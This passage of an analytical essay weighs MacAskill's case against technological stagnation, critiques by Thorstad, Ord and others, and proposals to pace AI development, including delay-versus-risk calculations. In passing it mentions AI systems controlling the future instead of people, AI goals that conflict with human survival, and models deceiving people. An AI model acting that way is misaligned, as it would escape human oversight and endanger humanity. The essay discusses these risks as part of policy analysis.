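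His most serious objection is that both models assume a single decision-maker who chooses the best policy for everyone. Safety is a global public good, so every country benefits from it regardless of who provides it, and each would rather let others provide it. The models also leave out the kind of conflict that began the time of perils, since a single decision-maker would never have built two rival nuclear arsenals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could cancel or reverse the benefit of growth, but argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting.

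If Thorstad is right that no safer period lies ahead, stagnation does not raise existential risk in the way MacAskill argues. If the annual risk is 0.1% at every level of technology, a 500-year stall is as dangerous as 500 years of progress. If further progress would have raised the annual risk, the stall delays that increase.

### Ord on bringing the end closer

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Toby Ord objects to the case for speeding up progress. He imagines a burst of progress that puts every part of civilisation, from science to moral norms, one year ahead of where it would have been. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends humanity.

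Suppose the quality of life would rise from 100 to 200 over humanity's remaining history, and faster progress brings each stage forward by a year. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example when an asteroid strikes, people skip one year at 100 and gain an extra year at 200. If progress itself causes the end, perhaps through an invention that soon kills everyone, the end also comes a year earlier, so people lose a year at 100 and gain nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears less music.

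Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether a catastrophe ever happens, while Ord asks how much good life there is before humanity ends. They partly agree, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their 2024 paper that faster growth can shorten humanity's expected future if a catastrophe is certain. They differ most over state risk, where each extra year at a dangerous level of technology adds risk. In that case, moving through that level faster can prevent humanity's end altogether. Ord allows for mixed cases like this and calls for modelling them. He does not claim that advancing progress is bad.

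Ord also concedes that his reasoning does not directly undermine the claim that "progress is better than stasis". MacAskill compares progress with a stall lasting centuries, so Ord's argument does not refute MacAskill's conclusion. It does count against inferring, as some readers might, that faster progress is beneficial because stopping is dangerous.

Differential progress means speeding up protective technologies and institutions relative to dangerous ones, rather than choosing a single speed for everything. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more good than changing the pace of all research. But Ord reasons in the Forethought essay that if advancing everything is harmful and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the rest must be worse than advancing everything. That might mean promoting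 moral and institutional progress while delaying science, technology and economic growth.

The idea also applies to a stagnating world. If the number of researchers is shrinking and they can make only a few more major advances, it matters a great deal which ones they pursue. Stagnation would be much less dangerous than MacAskill describes if researchers had concentrated on defences first.

### Growth as the source of danger

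*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a hostile review of MacAskill's book, rejects growth as the way out of the dangerous period. The reviewers argue that the attempt to control nature has pushed the planet past six of nine boundaries within which humanity can live safely. They also object to the word "stagnation", which they think makes any society without growth sound like a failure. Ecological economists describe a steady state as a dynamic equilibrium, in which much can change without the economy growing.

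Calling stagnation a steady state does not make it less dangerous if the world still has nuclear weapons and an annual risk of 0.1%. But the reviewers are right that institutions can improve while the economy stands still, and such improvements could lower the annual risk. They also propose removing some dangers altogether. They cite the computer scientist Bill Joy, who argued in 2000 that societies should decline to develop the most dangerous technologies, as governments had done with biological and chemical weapons.

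If that worked, humanity could be safe without further progress. The reviewers prefer a world of one million people per generation that lasts 300,000 years to a much larger one that destroys itself within a lifetime. At an annual risk of 0.1%, the smaller world would have almost no chance of lasting that long. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year, and at that rate the smaller world would have about a 71% chance. The proposal therefore requires people to remove almost all man-made danger and never bring it back. The record of weapons bans is mixed. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a vast secret programme to make them.

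### Evidence on the points in dispute

There is no direct evidence that an advanced society can be safe, because nobody has observed one. The low natural risk shows only how safe humanity was before it could destroy itself. But MacAskill's argument doesn't require perfect safety. If progress could quickly bring the annual risk down to 0.01%, the cumulative risk over 1,000 years would be about 10%. Spending the first 500 of those years stalled at an annual risk of 0.1% would raise it to about 42%. These figures exclude the risk during the transition to the safer level.

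Nobody has a good estimate of how much speed adds to the risk of each new technology. Gan notes that no one has measured how much protection AI safety research provides, and the same is probably true of most other dangerous technologies. Nuclear weapons are a suggestive case. The first atomic explosion came in 1945, but the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968, and faster progress in physics would probably not have sped up the negotiations much.

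There is better evidence that wealth increases safety, though most of it concerns people protecting themselves. Economists usually estimate γ to be between 1 and 2, the range required for the Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also cite an estimate that Americans in 2019 valued a year of life at roughly five times their annual consumption. Climate change is a closer parallel to existential risk, because every country shares the harm. Thorstad thinks rising wealth may prevent the most extreme warming but will not stop the world from doing irresponsible damage.

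Ord estimates that spending aimed specifically at existential risk was about $100 million in 2020, or roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of precautions against smaller disasters. Even a hundred times as much would be about 0.01% of world output.

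## What the argument implies for the speed of AI development

In 2022, MacAskill saw AI that could do research as the main way out of stagnation. He told 80,000 Hours that technology advances at its present pace because human research labour is limited. If AI took over the work, he said, people alive today might see the equivalent of thousands of years of progress. His worry about stagnation therefore applied mostly if AGI was a long way off. He counted stagnation as one reason to develop AI faster, but he also warned in that interview that AI systems might come to control the future instead of people.

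### MacAskill's views since 2025

Three years later, he was more worried about progress being too fast. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He thought this might soon lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that at least a century of technological progress happens in a decade.

To illustrate much faster technological progress, MacAskill imagined the events since 1925 squeezed into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real thirteen-day crisis, thought that leaders with only a day to decide would probably have acted more aggressively. Transition risk rises in this scenario because technology speeds up but human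 decision-making does not.

MacAskill recommended slowing the intelligence explosion, but to a pace that is still fast. He suggested economic growth of about 10% a year, which would double the economy about every seven years.

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers how to slow AI development. A country with a large lead in AI would have room to slow down at the crucial time. Governments could also require safety tests for any AI that helps to develop AI, or agree to limit how many chips and power stations they build each year. The main obstacle is that a rival might break such an agreement and leap ahead, and laws against improving software are hard to enforce. He is hopeful because political leaders have a lot to lose from an economy that doubles every six months, and because the United States and China would probably find out quickly if the other cheated.

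MacAskill has not applied this advice to the present. In online comments under the name wdmacaskill, he described himself as agnostic about whether to speed up or slow down AI now, leaning towards speeding up as "mildly good". He argued that if the intelligence explosion began sooner, it would be more gradual because less computing power would be available, and society would recognise the problem earlier. He also wanted the option to slow down later. Most recently, MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, suggests that once experts confirm that AI has crossed an agreed threshold, the United States should pause frontier development for one month and host an international convention to draft treaties.

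These views are compatible with his chapter on stagnation. A one-month pause, or growth of 10% a year, is nothing like centuries without progress.

### AI as research labour

In the growth model behind MacAskill's forecast, technological progress depends on research effort, which doesn't have to come from humans. In the earlier worked example, where each doubling of technology takes four times the effort, research effort must grow by 4% a year to keep technology growing at 2%. A shrinking population cannot sustain that growth for long, but computers might. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner put the historical growth of computing power at 20–30% a year.

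Only full automation of research removes the ceiling on technology. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work and people must still do the rest. If they all concentrate on that remaining tenth, research output rises at most tenfold. In the worked example, where the human workforce shrinks by 1% a year, that raises the ceiling from 2.2 to about 6.4 times today's level.

By late 2026, AI had proved major open theorems in mathematics. It was also writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and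 October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's research work probably explained most of the increase.

Full automation looks further off. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked frontier models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The models had never seen the human method, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Their best attempts achieved 15% of its gains, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This is a demanding comparison, because the human method was a published success and most research ideas fail. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement* reports an Anthropic experiment in which models given five to seven days on an open problem in AI safety improved performance by 97%, while two human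 researchers improved it by 23%. Two people are a very small sample, but the result makes it hard to argue that AI can only carry out other people's ideas.

AI research is also unusually easy to automate because so much of it is done on computers. But MacAskill pointed out in 2025 that AI might invent thousands of new drugs that would still have to go through human trials and regulatory approval. The same delays would affect vaccines and other defences against engineered pathogens. AI could therefore end stagnation overall while the defences that matter most to his argument still arrive slowly.

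MacAskill's one-in-three estimate for stagnation this century now looks too high. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of stagnation is two in three if AI doesn't take over most research this century, and zero if it does. His estimate then implies a 50% chance that AI will take over most research. If the evidence since 2022 has raised that chance to 85%, the chance of stagnation falls to 10%. The remaining risk comes more from whatever might stop AI, such as a major war or a lasting ban, than from falling birth rates alone. If the world permanently banned AI research, it would depend on human researchers again, and MacAskill's population argument would fully apply.

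### The case for acceleration

In *AI acceleration*, an article in his newsletter Faster, please!, the policy writer James Pethokoukis applies Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth and existential risk to AI. He argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than twenty means less time exposed to danger. Progress also makes societies rich enough to deal with problems they did not foresee. He concludes that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all".

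At an annual risk of 0.1%, taking five years instead of twenty avoids about 1.5 percentage points of risk. The faster pace would still increase total risk if it added more than about 0.15 points of transition risk to each of the ten steps. The benefit is larger if half-developed AI is dangerous for as long as people use it, as Pethokoukis seems to think. But he gives no reason to think the steps are equally safe at four times the speed, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result can reverse when they are not. Pethokoukis also acknowledges that Charles Jones recommends much more caution, using a separate model of AI.

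wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes a case closer to MacAskill's. The post argues that never developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be worse than a moderate existential risk, because "if no one builds it, everyone dies". On this view, humanity has to take the risk at some point, and the present wave of investment may be its best opportunity.

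### The case for pacing

Most prominent proposals to slow AI in 2026 do not call for stopping it. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories feared that automated research could improve AI faster than people could learn to control it. They wanted the option to slow down, which no company or country has while each fears falling behind.

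In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he supports slowing down now but did not in 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about this from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

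In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejected a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It proposed instead that companies be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one, and that a government agency be able to extend the wait.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, estimates how much delay this would cause. Even if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, he expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which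 would require an agreement with China because the American lead is much shorter. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

### How much risk is worth taking

Growiec and Prettner ask how high a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the wealth that AI could bring. They compare a world that never develops transformative AI, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with one in which AI takes over all economic decisions. There, consumption might grow by 30% a year, but there is some chance that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once.

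Whether the gamble is worth taking depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call γ. If γ is 1 and people discount the future at 3% a year, the gamble is worth taking at any extinction risk below about 45%. At a γ of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, the limit falls to 0.28% (a misprint in their text gives 0.0028%). At a γ of 2, it is about 0.001%. When γ is above 1, even unlimited wealth adds only a finite amount of value to an already comfortable life, so it cannot justify much risk of losing that life.

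In the model, a world without AI has steady growth and no existential risk, which leaves out both of MacAskill's concerns. With γ at 1.5, setting growth without AI to zero raises the tolerable risk only from 0.28% to about 0.4%. If growth continues but there is an existential risk of 0.1% a year, which safe AI would end, the tolerable risk rises to about 3.5%, or about 9% with a discount rate of 1% instead of 3%. In this model, almost all the harm of going without AI comes from the continuing existential risk rather than the lost income.

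But this is a choice between building AI now and never building it. A society can also wait until the risk is lower.

### How long a delay can pay

McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying AI development tends to reduce total existential risk when the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks that AI could end, and to increase it otherwise. The size of the effect depends on the length of the delay.

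Let b be the annual background risk that safe AI would end, q₀ the chance that AI built now causes an existential catastrophe, and q₁ the chance if people build it n years later. Delay improves humanity's odds of survival if

(1 − b)^n × (1 − q₁) > 1 − q₀

The table uses MacAskill's background risk of 0.1% a year and both ends of the 1–10% range he gave in his online comments for existential risk from AI.

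| Length of delay | Background risk during the delay | If AI risk is 10% now, it must fall below | If AI risk is 1% now, it must fall below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.025% | 9.98% | 0.98% |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.1% | 0.005% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 5.4% | Cannot pay |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 0.5% | Cannot pay |

If AI built now would carry a 10% risk, a ten-year delay needs to remove only about a tenth of that risk to be worthwhile. A hundred-year delay would have to remove nearly all of it, and a delay of more than about 105 years would not be worthwhile even if AI became perfectly safe. If the risk is only 1%, ten years is too long in practice. A 90-day delay needs to reduce the risk by only about 0.025 percentage points, so almost any improvement in safety would justify it. Postponing superintelligence to 2040 would be worthwhile if it brought a 10% risk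 below about 9%.

The calculation assumes that safe AI ends the background risk completely and at once. If it ended only half of that risk, waiting would add about half as much risk. The calculation also assumes that nothing else reduces the background risk in the meantime. But far-UVC lamps, which MacAskill was enthusiastic about in 2022, might kill viruses and bacteria in the air of occupied rooms, and people could install them without superintelligence. At a background risk of 0.01% a year, a hundred-year delay would add no more risk than a ten-year delay at 0.1%.

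Other considerations favour faster development. Existing AI could help people make weapons during the delay, which would raise the background risk. If only the more careful developers waited, a less careful one might build superintelligence first, and q₁ could end up higher than q₀. The calculation also covers only humanity's survival, so it leaves out the people who would die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured.

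Nobody knows how much a year of delay would lower the risk from AI. Amodei expects a delay of one or two years to help a great deal, while Lifland doubts that is long enough to make superintelligence safe with high confidence. Both could be right, since a year or two might cut the risk substantially and still leave it unacceptably high. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, though, a delay of up to about ten years needs to reduce it only a little to break even.

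### Whether a short pause would become a long one

The usual reply is that nobody can choose the length of a pause in advance. wolajacy argues that AI now advances quickly because of enormous investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would scare investors away, so it "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. Restarting would be difficult, and only computer chips would keep gradually improving.

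Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and a ten-year pause would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5% but might stretch to a hundred years with no added benefit. The pause still lowers total risk if the chance of it stretching that long is below about 50%. If the pause might instead become permanent, with the background risk staying the same forever, the chance of permanence has to be below about 4%. For a 90-day pause that lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, that chance has to be below about 1%. Even a small chance of permanence is therefore a serious objection. But MacAskill expects even a long stagnation to end eventually, and an AI winter would probably end sooner, because any country or company could gain a great deal by restarting.

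There are precedents on both sides. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and at the Asilomar conference the following year they agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. American utilities, however, ordered hardly any new nuclear reactors for about three decades after the late 1970s because of high costs and public fear, even though no law had banned them.

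The form of a slowdown affects this danger. Under a waiting period like Amodei's, companies could still train and sell models, so they would keep much of the income that attracts investors. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* argues that a steady slowdown avoids the problem of deciding when to restart, because it can continue until superintelligence arrives. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, wants something milder. In a comment quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he says that he and most of the signatories he knows want only a temporary slowdown, during which AI would still improve much faster than it does now.
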